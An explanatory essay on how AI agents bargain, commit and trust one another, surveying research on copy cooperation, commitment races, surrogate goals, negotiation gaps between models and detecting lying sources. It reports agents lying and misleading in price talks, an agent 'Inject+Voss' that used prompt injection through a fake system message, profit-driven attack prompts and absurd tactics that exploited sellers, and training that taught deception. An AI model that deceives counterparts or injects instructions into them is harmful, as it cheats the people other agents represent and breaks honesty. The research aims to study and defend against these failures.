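Causal decision theorists reject this argument. They think an agent should judge an action by what it causes, and an agent's honesty is evidence that its copy will be honest but doesn't cause it to be. On this view, cheating still scores higher whatever the copy does, as in the ordinary dilemma.

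The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, which *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses to compare the two approaches. A clear box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1 million or nothing. A reliable predictor has put the million in the closed box only if it expected you to leave the $1,000. Leaving the $1,000 is strong evidence that the closed box holds the million, but taking it makes you $1,000 richer whatever the closed box holds.

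The objection is weaker for a company that trains a model than for the model itself. Training affects every copy, so a company that trains its model to be honest with copies causes both sides to be honest. Even a causal decision theorist can approve of such training. The objection applies again if Ana can privately tell her agent to cheat, because her instruction changes only one copy.

#### What similar agents have done

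*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can induce cooperation between language models. One of its measures is how often two models give the same answers to a set of decision-theory questions, including one about exact copies in a prisoner's dilemma. Two agents answering at random would match about 34 per cent of the time, so agreement near that rate means very little. Models that agree about a puzzle may also choose differently when they have something to gain.

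Similar agents can also match each other's bad choices. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents that could talk to each other played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They all settled on the same strategy and then cheated at the same time, which badly reduced their scores. Perhaps each cheated when it looked most profitable, without considering that the others would do the same. In our game, an agent that expected 5 points for cheating alone would have got 1. Agents that reasoned about being copies would have had an argument for staying honest. Anthropic gives no scores for this experiment, so we know that this failure can happen but not how common it is.

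Anthropic found similar conformity in other tasks:

- When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code exactly the same name.
- Over half of another group, asked to each make something impressive, built either image-rendering software or compilers that could compile themselves. The agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other.
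- Agents sharing a job queue flooded it with automatic requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

The job queue shows why copies can be worse than strangers at some kinds of cooperation. Suppose two agents need a machine that only one can use at a time. If they always make the same choice, either both ask for it or neither does. If each privately flips a coin to decide, exactly one asks half the time, and no other shared probability does better. To take turns, copies need an agreed difference between them, such as a number or a place in a schedule. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on such rules. It also expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, since they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude.

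A human cannot join an agreement between copies as one of the copies. An AI might predict Ana well enough to match her likely choice, but she could not know whether it was doing so unless she could predict the AI equally well. Her practical option is to use the same model as Ben, so that they both benefit if the two copies deal honestly with each other.

### Binding commitments

A promise helps only if the other side expects the agent to keep it. Agents sometimes keep promises that nothing enforces. Anthropic reports that Claude agents with conflicting instructions held a performance contest, and the losers gave way. A binding commitment doesn't rely on such good behaviour, because it removes the option of breaking the promise. For example, Ana and Ben could hand the money and the bicycle to a third party that releases them only when it has both. Neither can then cheat, and each gets 3 points.

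An agent can use the same ability to lock in a demand. Suppose two flexible agents would settle on $80 for the bicycle, halfway between Ben's minimum of $60 and Ana's maximum of $100. If Ben's agent first proves that it can never sell for less than $95, Ana's agent does best to pay $95. If Ana's agent first proves that it can never pay more than $65, Ben's agent does best to accept $65. The table shows Ana's gain in dollars, followed by Ben's.

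| | Ben's agent stays flexible | Ben's agent commits to $95 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's agent stays flexible** | 20, 20 | 5, 35 |
| **Ana's agent commits to $65** | 35, 5 | 0, 0 |

Each agent does better by committing if the other hasn't, so each has a reason to commit first. If both commit before seeing the other's commitment, the sale fails and their principals lose the whole $40. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each commits with probability 3/4. The sale then fails 56 per cent of the time, and each principal gains $8.75 on average, less than half of what flexible agents would have gained for them.

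Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that such races could end in disaster among advanced AIs. His argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. They ignore whether someone behaved badly to create the options they now face, so they give in to an unfair commitment if resisting would leave them worse off. That rewards whoever commits first, and an agent in a hurry may commit before it understands its opponent. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs, gives the example of two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource. If neither can verify the other's commitment in time, the successors are locked into demands that total 120 per cent.

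One reply is that a sensible agent would not reward this behaviour. If everyone knows that Ana's agent refuses unfair offers even when that means losing the sale, Ben gains nothing by committing to one. I expect this would deter the most extreme demands, but two agents with honest, differing ideas of fairness would still clash. For example, the sale fails if Ana's agent thinks a fair buyer should pay at most $75 and Ben's thinks a fair seller should accept at least $85.

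#### Safe Pareto improvements

Ana and Ben could try to avoid the race by agreeing on $80 in advance. But Ben has no reason to accept $80 if he expects Ana's agent to give way and pay $95, and Ana may be just as optimistic. A safe Pareto improvement works despite this disagreement because it changes how the agents bargain so that every party does at least as well as it would have done otherwise, whatever that would have been.

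*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates the idea with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each sends a representative with an army, who can either demand the desert or hold back.

| | Country B demands | Country B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Country A holds back** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries demand the desert, they fight a war and get −3 each. The countries could instead tell their representatives not to fight, but to choose as though a clash of demands still gave each country −3. The representatives would face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. But if both demanded the desert, there would be no war, and each country would actually get 1 point. All other results would stay the same.

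In the equilibrium where both representatives choose at random, each demands the desert a quarter of the time. War breaks out in one case in 16, and preventing it raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The change cannot hurt either country, so they do not need to know these odds. Each country's instruction must apply only if the other gives the same one, since otherwise one could send its army against an unarmed neighbour. The scheme also assumes that representatives play two games with the same structure the same way, even when they know that the clash in one is harmless.

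Sometimes only part of the damage can be removed. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example based on Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each chooses whether to swerve. Each driver loses 9 points in a crash and gains 3 if both swerve. Their scheme replaces the crash with a lottery that has a 5/12 chance of a crash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve, for an average of −2 points each. Payments between the drivers make the other outcomes at least as good as before for both. In randomly generated games, allowing such payments made safe improvements available substantially more often.

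#### Giving an agent something harmless to protect

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Ben's business unless his agent leaves the market. Ben could make his agent care as much about preventing the rival from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. The rival could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and Ben would lose nothing if it did.

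Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, using 101 threat scenarios on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all now old models. An agent passed if it gave in to threats of burning money as often as it normally gave in to the equivalent harmful threats. Explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked poorly. Further training worked much better, as did splitting the task into three separate conversations, in which the model first decided whether there was a surrogate threat, then rewrote it as an ordinary one, then answered the rewritten version without seeing the original.

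The three-step method also had smaller side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the probability of the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, while further training changed it by about 9. But GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats and produced usable answers in only 55 scenarios.

These tests cover only the threatened side. The rival must also believe that the agent has the surrogate goal, and must choose the harmless threat. If the agent cares equally about both threats, the rival has no reason to prefer the harmless one, so the Center on Long-Term Risk describes a version in which the agent cares slightly more about the harmless threat.

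#### Why agents might refuse

Making conflict less damaging may encourage larger demands. Ben's agent might more often hold out for $95 if it knew that a failed negotiation would do little harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects agents to join such a scheme only if joining does not lead the other side to bargain harder. Agents might also disagree about which safe improvement to use, which would recreate the original problem.

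*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes a form of renegotiation. Each program works out what the original programs would have done, and if the result would be wasteful, both switch to an outcome that is better for each. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the existing proof that agents would choose to take part requires them to verify how the others would have acted under different commitments, which is a demanding form of readable code. An early commitment, or a strict ban on an AI changing its goals, could prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal later.

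Humans already make binding commitments through contracts, deposits and treaties. Oesterheld and Conitzer's representatives could themselves be people whose pay depends on following the agreed instructions. The main disadvantage for humans is speed. A contract may take days to write, while an AI might commit in a fraction of a second, so a person bargaining directly would usually lose a race to commit first. An AI's commitment to a person is also worth little unless someone the person trusts can check that the AI cannot undo it.

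## Do stronger AI agents take advantage of weaker ones in trade?

Agents that haggle in ordinary language usually cannot read each other's code or check each other's commitments, so the price depends on how well each agent bargains and how honest it is. Suppose Ana's agent runs on a better model than Ben's and buys his bicycle for $65, when evenly matched agents would have settled on $80. Ben gets $15 less. If his agent gave way too early, he needs a better agent. If Ana's agent lied to his, a better agent or a rule against lying might help.

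### What a less skilful agent costs

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over real electronic devices, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and only the buyer's agent knew the buyer's budget. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The researchers then compared games between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest bargainers, with games in which a weaker model replaced one copy.

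| Weaker model | When it bought, it paid | When it sold, it received |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2% more | 14% less |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2% more | 8% less |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1% more | 7% less |

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes weak sellers' losses as up to 14 per cent of profit, but the percentages compare sale prices. The share of profit lost is larger, because the whole reduction in price comes out of profit. A dealer who pays $80 for something and sells it for $86 instead of $100 loses 14 per cent of the price and 70 per cent of the profit. Weak buyers had less to lose. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 settled about 6 per cent below the retail price, so a buyer that won no discount would have paid only 6 or 7 per cent more.

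Unlike that experiment, Anthropic's Project Deal involved an actual exchange of goods, and it tested how having a weaker agent affected real people. Anthropic ran four versions of this staff marketplace at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Goods changed hands in only one of the all-Opus versions, and nobody knew which version was real until the end. That version produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

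For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. These are large differences in a market where the median price was $12. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each. In one case, an Opus agent sold a person's broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it for the same person to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic cautions that the agents chose their own trading partners, so the price gaps may partly reflect Opus being better at finding good opportunities. But finding a keen buyer is also a skill, and the person with the Haiku agent is worse off in either case.

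Some agents now bargain better than trained people. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on exercises from business-school negotiation courses. They also had students at the end of such a course sell a property to an agent running GPT-5. The agent took 60.3 per cent of the surplus, the value that the sale created. In the bicycle sale, that split would give Ana about $24 of the $40 and Ben $16. The students got 53.8 per cent in a job negotiation with several terms to settle, for which they had just received extra coaching, but a lead that small could be due to chance.

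A weaker model's disadvantage is partly fixable. PieArena gave agents two extra steps, one to track what the other side seemed to want and one to plan each round. In negotiations over several terms, this lifted Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 from twelfth place to seventh, while the best models gained little. The extra steps also made some agents worse at arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 80 per cent to 57 per cent.

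### Warmth, aggression and tricks

Instructions can matter as much as the model. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues held a competition at MIT in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences in their results came from the prompts. Every agent negotiated with every other over the sale of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer, in about 120,000 negotiations in total. The published version covers over 180,000, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

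Another AI model scored each prompt for warmth and for dominance. Warm agents reached agreement more often, which earned them more points overall in the lease and job negotiations. They got a smaller share of each deal than colder agents, while dominant agents got a larger share. Warmth increases an agent's total gain if the extra deals make up for the smaller share. For example, an agent that gains $18 in 90 per cent of its negotiations averages $16.20 per negotiation, while one that gains $25 in 60 per cent averages $15.

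One contestant's agent, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to make money. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport above all else, then use everything it learned from listening to get "every drop of value". It did well on every measure, so a friendly manner is poor evidence that an agent intends to be generous.

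The overall winner, "NegoMate", worked through its aims, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before each negotiation. It reached agreement 81 per cent of the time and claimed more value for itself than 93 per cent of agents. Its opponents also rated it highly.

The agent that claimed the most value, "Inject+Voss", cheated by using prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to an AI in text that it reads as part of its task. It sent its opponent a fake system message that asked for three offers, from the opening one to the best and final, and promised that the answers "will not be visible to me". The agent then read the answers and used them to bargain. Its opponents' satisfaction ratings put it in the bottom 4 per cent, and it lost the competition because the ranking counted satisfaction. A used-bicycle market has no such ranking, so Ben can penalise Ana for a trick like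 this only if he expects to deal with her again or can warn others about her.

In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to negotiate aggressively had no significant effect on how often it sold things or the prices it got, once Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. The experiments differ in too many ways to be sure why, but one likely reason is effort. MIT's contestants tested and refined their prompts over several days, while Anthropic's staff described their preferences in interviews of under ten minutes.

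### Does lying pay?

AI agents often lie when they bargain, but most gain little from it. In PieArena, Zhu and colleagues used AI judges to identify lies. Lie rates were about 40 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, 34 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 32 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 11 per cent for Grok 4, which still bargained competitively. Many models lied more when they were negotiating only a price. The lie rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 6 per cent in negotiations over several terms to 47 per cent in those over price alone, perhaps because claims about costs and rival offers are hard to check.

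Agents that lied more than their opponents got a larger share of the surplus, but the estimated gap between always lying and never lying was only 3.2 percentage points, or about $1.30 on the bicycle. Lying may not have caused even that gap, since the finding is a correlation and the agents differed in other ways.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested whether agents deceive opponents who know less than they do. Two copies of one model bargained over cheap groceries and household goods for up to six rounds. In each round, both named a price at the same time and sent a message. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, the sale went through at the midpoint. The experimenters varied whether each agent knew the other's price limit or only the range it came from. Theory predicts that the better-informed agent will take most of the surplus.

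The agent that knew both sides' limits got the smaller share of the surplus. Claude Sonnet 4.6 buyers got 70 per cent when only the seller's agent knew both limits, and sellers got 68 per cent when only the buyer's agent did. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B showed the same pattern.

The better-informed agents also misled their opponents. An AI judge rated their honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (candour even against their own interest). They averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 meant misleading but technically true. One seller that could have accepted $1.29 called its $1.95 offer a "fair price". The uninformed agents tended to be slightly too trusting but still came out ahead.

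Not knowing the other side's limit made the agents bolder. If Ana's agent knows that Ben will not go below $60, it has no reason to offer $45. If it knows only that his limit is between $30 and $65, it may open at $45 and end up with a lower price. In the experiment, uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's true limit in about two thirds of trials, compared with 5 to 7 per cent when both sides knew everything. The informed agents opened more softly and conceded more. The offers mattered more than the messages, since the uninformed side kept an advantage when the team removed GPT-5.2's messages.

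This doesn't mean knowing less is a good plan against a capable opponent. Both agents always ran on the same model, and the effect did not appear with the smaller Qwen3-8B. An informed agent that bargained hard could have done much better.

### Agents that learn to take money

Training an AI agent for profit can lead it to take advantage of weaker ones. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by rewarding it only for its own gains. Training it as a buyer moved prices in its favour by 45 per cent of the surplus, and training it as a seller moved them by 35 or 47 per cent, depending on the method. The more effective method raised the average price above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer typically lost money by agreeing.

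Honesty fell at the same time, by about 0.35 points on the four-point scale for the trained buyer and up to 0.72 for the trained seller, although nothing in the training rewarded lying itself. The trained buyer's price advantage almost disappeared when the agents could not send messages, so the advantage came largely from what it told the seller. Skill becomes harder to distinguish from deceit here, because an agent that learns whatever earns money will learn to deceive if deceiving earns money.

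When the team trained a single agent to play both buyer and seller against itself, the agent became stronger as a seller and did not learn to deal fairly. Fewer sales went through, which wasted up to 14 per cent of the available surplus.

An attacker can also get this effect by searching for better prompts, without retraining a model, as Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) did in *Profit is the Red Team*. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Theirs is profit-driven because only the attacker's earnings guide the search, and nobody tells the attacker what an attack should look like. The search takes a few prompts for the attacking agent, generates variations, plays several games with each against the target, keeps the prompts that earned the most, and repeats.

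In one game, two agents divided 100 points, and each had 30 points deducted if they reached a deal. A deal therefore gained them 40 points in total, or 20 each if they split evenly. Before the search, the attacker averaged 20 to 22 points against every target. The table shows its average after the search and the most the target can have averaged, given that the two can gain at most 40 points between them.

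| Target model | Attacker's average gain | Target's average gain, at most |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.0 | −25.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.5 | −24.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 55.3 | −15.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 42.4 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1 | 0.9 |

Five of the six targets would have done better by refusing every deal. GPT-5.2 roughly broke even, though with only 20 games its true average could be much higher or lower. The attackers worked out on their own how to probe for information, anchor the bargaining on an extreme number, and falsely claim to be committed to a price.

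The targets could not learn from their losses, like the frozen agent in Google's prisoner's dilemma experiment. A shopping agent that thousands of people use is in a similar position between updates, and an attacker can practise on it with little effort. Wang and colleagues also turned the failures into short rules for the target's prompt. These rules stopped most of the old attacks, but an attacker could respond by searching for new ones.

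In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues at Microsoft looked for tactics that no human negotiator would try. They had a language model generate about 30,000 of them from ideas in 2,500 Wikipedia articles. One buyer, using a tactic drawn from an article on neural networks, claimed its wallet was in "the saturated region of a sigmoid function" and could not pay more than $3. Other buyers invented a "Geneva Coffee Convention" that capped the price of a coffee bean at $2.

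The buyers, all running GPT-5, used these tactics on a seller with ten coffee beans. The seller valued each bean at $4 and the buyer at $8, so any price in between benefited both. In 1,000 games without the tactics, GPT-5 never sold at a loss. With them, GPT-5 sold at a loss in 0.5 per cent of games, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2 per cent and the small model Qwen3-4B in 17.1 per cent. These rates leave out milder exploitation, such as talking a seller down from $6 to $4.10, which is still above the seller's $4 valuation.

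The gap between large and small models was similar for prompt injection. In Microsoft's earlier Magentic Marketplace experiments, injected instructions worked on GPT-4o and smaller models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. More skilled agents therefore seem better protected against both deceit and hard bargaining, so users with weaker agents could lose money to either.

### Who pays, and would they notice?

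When a weaker agent gets a worse deal, the person or business it represents bears the loss. Zhu and colleagues worry about shoppers whose phones run small models while large merchants use powerful ones in the cloud. Small businesses could lose more than shoppers, because weak sellers did much worse than weak buyers in the same experiments. Stanford HAI mentions suppliers with limited resources that must negotiate with the automated purchasing systems of Fortune 500 companies.

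Agents can also lose money without an opponent doing anything clever. Qwen2.5-7B broke the buyer's spending limit in about 12 per cent of cases and GPT-3.5 in about 6 per cent, most often when the limit was low. Stanford HAI describes an agent with $500 to spend on an iPhone that agreed to pay $900. Some agents with generous budgets revealed them when asked, and the seller then raised the price above retail. Agents with more to spend also won discounts that were up to 9 percentage points smaller. Part of that gap is automatic, since a buyer with little money can complete a purchase only if the discount is large.

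A poor bargain may leave no visible sign, unlike a $400 overspend, which appears on a bank statement. Project Deal's participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a seven-point scale, with 4 as the fair midpoint. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. With so few people, the difference could reflect a real preference or chance.

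These participants had a better chance of noticing than most customers would, because Anthropic showed them the results of all four markets. An ordinary customer sees only one. If Ben's agent sells his bicycle for $65, he sees a price above his $60 minimum and may be pleased. Deceit is just as hard for him to spot. The judge in the *Used Car Salesbots?* experiments could recognise misleading claims because it was shown both sides' limits, but Ben never sees the buyer's.

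Newer models have replaced every OpenAI, Anthropic and Google model in these experiments, even the most recent ones tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-3.5 was already old when Zhu and colleagues tested it. The exact losses are out of date, and the best current agents probably make fewer of these mistakes. But most of the losses came from a mismatch between two agents, and better models won't remove that mismatch as long as some people use cheaper or older ones.

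### How a model that nobody uses can change who gains

An AI model can cost someone money without taking part in a negotiation. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, call this the Poisoned Apple effect. In their example, Alice and Bob must divide a sum of money, and each picks an AI model to bargain for them. A regulator sets the rules, such as whether the agents may send messages and how many rounds they get. It works out which models Alice and Bob would choose in a Nash equilibrium under each set of rules, then picks the rules with the fairest result.

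At first there are four models, and the regulator finds rules that lead to an almost equal split. Alice then releases a fifth model, E, which Bob may use too. Under the old rules, Alice would switch to E and the result would be less fair, so the regulator adopts the rules that are fairest with E available. Under the new rules, neither Alice nor Bob wants to use E, but Alice does better than before E's release and Bob does worse.

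| Situation | Does anyone use E? | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules, before E exists | No | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Old rules, if the regulator kept them | Yes, Alice | – | – | 0.976 |
| New rules, after E's release | No | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.99 |

The dashes mark an outcome that the regulator prevents. Its fairness score of 0.976 is about the same as that of a 58 to 42 split. The possibility of that outcome alone gives Alice 0.03 more and Bob 0.04 less.

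This is closer to leverage than to manipulation, as Shapira and colleagues call it, because nobody has misled the regulator, who is right about what Alice would do with E. A company might also shift money from Bob to Alice without planning to, by releasing E for quite different reasons.

To see how common the effect might be, the team used records of about 80,000 simulated games between 13 models. They worked out what would happen if each model were released into every possible set of the others, giving 53,079 releases for each combination of game type and regulator's aim. Many releases helped one side and hurt the other. In up to about three in ten of those, the regulator changed the rules and neither side used the new model.

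Letting the regulator ban models can make this worse. When the regulator could ban one model as well as change the rules, the share of these cases rose from 25.0 to 40.6 per cent in bargaining games where the aim was fairness. The best response to E may be to ban some other model and change the rules too, which gives a release more ways to shift the outcome. The effect eventually shrinks as the regulator gains the power to ban more models. Leaving the rules unchanged also has a drawback, since they were no longer the best ones after roughly half of all releases.

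This regulator can work out every equilibrium and rewrite the rules immediately, which no real regulator can do. Shapira and colleagues do not claim the effect has occurred in a real market. Their 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are all out of date, so the percentages may not hold for current models. The mechanism, however, requires only a regulator who responds to what people could do with a new model.

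## Can AI agents deceive each other, and can they tell when they are deceived?

Agents that misled each other about prices usually gained little. But Ana's agent also depends on other agents for facts it cannot check, such as whether a bicycle has a cracked frame or how long delivery will take. It can make mistakes by believing a lie or ignoring the truth, and AI agents did both in experiments in 2026.

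### Finding one liar among four scouts

In August 2026, Anthropic tested how well its models notice an unreliable source. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. Its only information came from four scripted scouts, each of which reported part of the truth. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

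Suppose traffic moves at 40 km/h on the hill road and 50 km/h on the valley road. Two honest scouts report 40 for the hill road and the liar reports 90. An agent that averages the three reports gets about 57 and takes the slower hill road. If it instead drops the scout who disagrees with the other two, it gets 40 and takes the valley road. It can also disregard that scout later, even when no other scout has seen the same road.

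Anthropic used these two policies as baselines. "Trust everyone" always averages all the reports, while "learn who lies" excludes a scout once it has contradicted two others. As the liar lied more often in the routing task, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed at about 85 per cent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62 per cent. In all four scenarios Anthropic tried, newer models generally came closer to the better baseline.

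The test used a weak liar that worked alone, lied at a fixed rate and never adapted to the listener. A better liar could tell the truth until an important decision came up. It could also get two other agents to repeat its story, and a listener using "learn who lies" would then reject the honest scout.

### When the odd one out is right

Suppose four agents are choosing a bicycle for Ana. They all know that one model is cheaper and lighter, but only one agent knows that its frame tends to crack. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the shared facts favour the wrong choice and only some members of the group know the facts that should decide it. The agent that knows about the frame has to realise that its information is decisive, speak up, and persuade the others to trust it over the apparent consensus.

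Anthropic gave groups of four agents choices like this about hiring, investment and property, and ran 400 episodes per model. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of the other models did so between 17 and 36 per cent of the time. Tossing one coin for the whole group would have been right 50 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the tasks themselves were not hard.

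Other companies' models have the same weakness. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested 15 models and found that discussion helped, but groups did not reliably bring out what only one member knew. People have this weakness too. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which human groups spent much more time on facts they all shared, and were less likely to find the right answer when the decisive facts were private.

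Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, built a formal model of how the right answer gets lost. Suppose nearly everyone in a large team is wrong, so the few agents who are right always face a majority against them. In each round, such an agent repeats the majority's answer with probability *c*, and if it does so, it comes to hold that answer itself with probability *a*. Otherwise it states its own answer, and disagreement makes agents reconsider. Let *γ* be the net rate at which reconsidering moves agents to the right answer. Each round then multiplies the correct minority by about

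1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*.

The minority grows only if *c* is below *γ*/(*γ* + *a*). With *a* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.6, which match one of the team's simulations, the threshold is about 0.55. If agents withhold their dissent 30 per cent of the time (*c* = 0.3), the minority grows by 27 per cent a round. If they withhold it 80 per cent of the time (*c* = 0.8), it shrinks by 28 per cent.

Experiments with nine language models broadly fitted this. Agents voiced more dissent when told to answer honestly and less when told to value cohesion. Teams further above their threshold gained less from discussion. Models that reason at length before answering spoke up more often but also adopted the majority's view more readily. This kept them above the threshold, though switching off their reasoning helped.

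Agents in this formal model may hide their doubts, but none tries to mislead the team, and reconsidering usually leads to the right answer. A team that reconsiders whenever someone disagrees would do well on hidden profiles, but one lying scout could easily mislead it.

### Why more suspicion cannot fix both failures

Suppose an agent gives each claim a plausibility score and believes any claim that scores above a cut-off. The scores of false claims follow a bell curve centered on 0, and those of true claims follow one centered on a higher number, *d*. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. A more suspicious agent has a higher cut-off, while an agent that is better at telling true claims from false ones has a higher *d*.

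| Judgement (*d*) | Cut-off | Share of false claims believed | Share of true claims believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 84% |
| 1 | 1 | 16% | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 2% | 16% |
| 2 | 1 | 16% | 84% |

With *d* at 1, making the agent more suspicious protects it from the lying scout but also makes it more likely to dismiss the colleague who knows about the cracked frame, so only better judgement improves both columns.

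*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) used this method to measure seven models. Simulated users told the models that their answers were wrong, and were sometimes right. OpenAI's two GPT-6 models had the best judgement, with *d* between 1.5 and 1.8. The DeepSeek and Ministral models scored below 0.9. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B gave way so often, whether or not the user was right, that the study could not reliably estimate its judgement.

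The team then instructed three of the models to change an answer only for reasons that held up when re-examined. When users claimed to be experts, Llama gave in to those who were wrong 11 per cent of the time, down from 97, but it also accepted corrections from those who were right only 38 per cent of the time, down from 99. The instruction made GPT-6 Luna less likely to change its answers but no better at judging when it should. When users cited a textbook that the model could not look up, five of the seven models gave way more readily. Four of the seven, not all of them among those five, became worse at telling good challenges from bad.

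Models did much better when they had something to check. As customer-service agents, they were allowed to change an account only if the system confirmed the customer's identity. Five of the seven models never broke this rule under pressure, including some that readily abandoned correct answers. The pressure came from users, though, and a model may defer less to another agent.

### Advice from another agent

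Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, replaced the scripted liar with a language model that wrote its own advice. GPT-5 advised six models from different companies as they looked for a safe download, chose among online listings or picked a fix for insecure code. GPT-5 had the right answer and instructions either to help or to mislead. Malicious advice cut the models' success rate by 40.6 percentage points on average, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9.

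The models could tell good advice from bad when asked. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the malicious adviser's recommendations at −0.47 on average and the helpful adviser's at 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models are able to judge the advice but trust the adviser without doing so.

They tried two remedies. One was a sentence in the prompt warning that the advice might be manipulative. The other, which they call a vigilance harness, splits the decision into separate queries. One works out which action the adviser wants, another rates that action without seeing the adviser's arguments, and a third chooses an action with no advice at all. A formula then weighs the two choices, giving the adviser more or less weight as the ratings come in. Combining their averages gives the change in success compared with having no adviser, in percentage points:

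| Protection | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | −40.6 | +19.9 |
| Warning | −22.5 | +4.3 |
| Harness | −4.2 | +2.7 |

An agent that ignored its adviser would score 0 in both columns, and the harness comes close to that, removing most of the harm and most of the benefit. On these averages, an unprotected agent does better than one with the harness as long as fewer than about 32 per cent of advisers are malicious. That calculation treats every failure as equally bad, although downloading a virus can do far more harm than missing the best bargain. It also assumes that malicious advisers are no more likely to approach agents that trust them. There were only 24 tasks, so the exact figures could easily change.

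### Can agents learn whom to trust?

*CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulated a simplified New York in which 150 "Blue" agents tried to reach their destinations while 100 "Red" agents tried to talk them into passing billboards. Blue agents did not know which agents were Red. After each round of journeys, the researchers retrained both sides on examples of desirable and undesirable behaviour, then ran the simulation again.

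Over ten generations, the share of Blue agents that reached their destination rose unevenly from 46.0 to 57.3 per cent. The share that visited a billboard fell from 76.0 per cent to a low of 70.7 per cent in the eighth generation, then returned to 76.0 per cent in the tenth. At the low point, only eight fewer agents out of 150 visited a billboard than at the start, which could be chance. The Blue agents may still have learned something, because the Red agents were learning too.

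Blue agents rejected more than 90 per cent of individual suggestions to visit a billboard, but they also rejected between 83 and 88 per cent of useful suggestions from other Blue agents. Over the generations, they became only slightly better at telling honest suggestions from malicious ones. At the start they followed 12 per cent of the honest suggestions and 7 per cent of the malicious ones, compared with about 16 and 7 per cent in the last generation.

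Among Blue agents that initially rejected a malicious suggestion, 84.6 per cent still ended up at a billboard. The rate was 56.6 per cent for agents with one Red contact and 94.8 per cent for those with several. The Red agents' persistence probably explains part of the difference, but agents on longer journeys also have more chances to meet Red agents and to reach a billboard by accident. All the agents used one small model, Qwen3-4B, so other models might behave quite differently.

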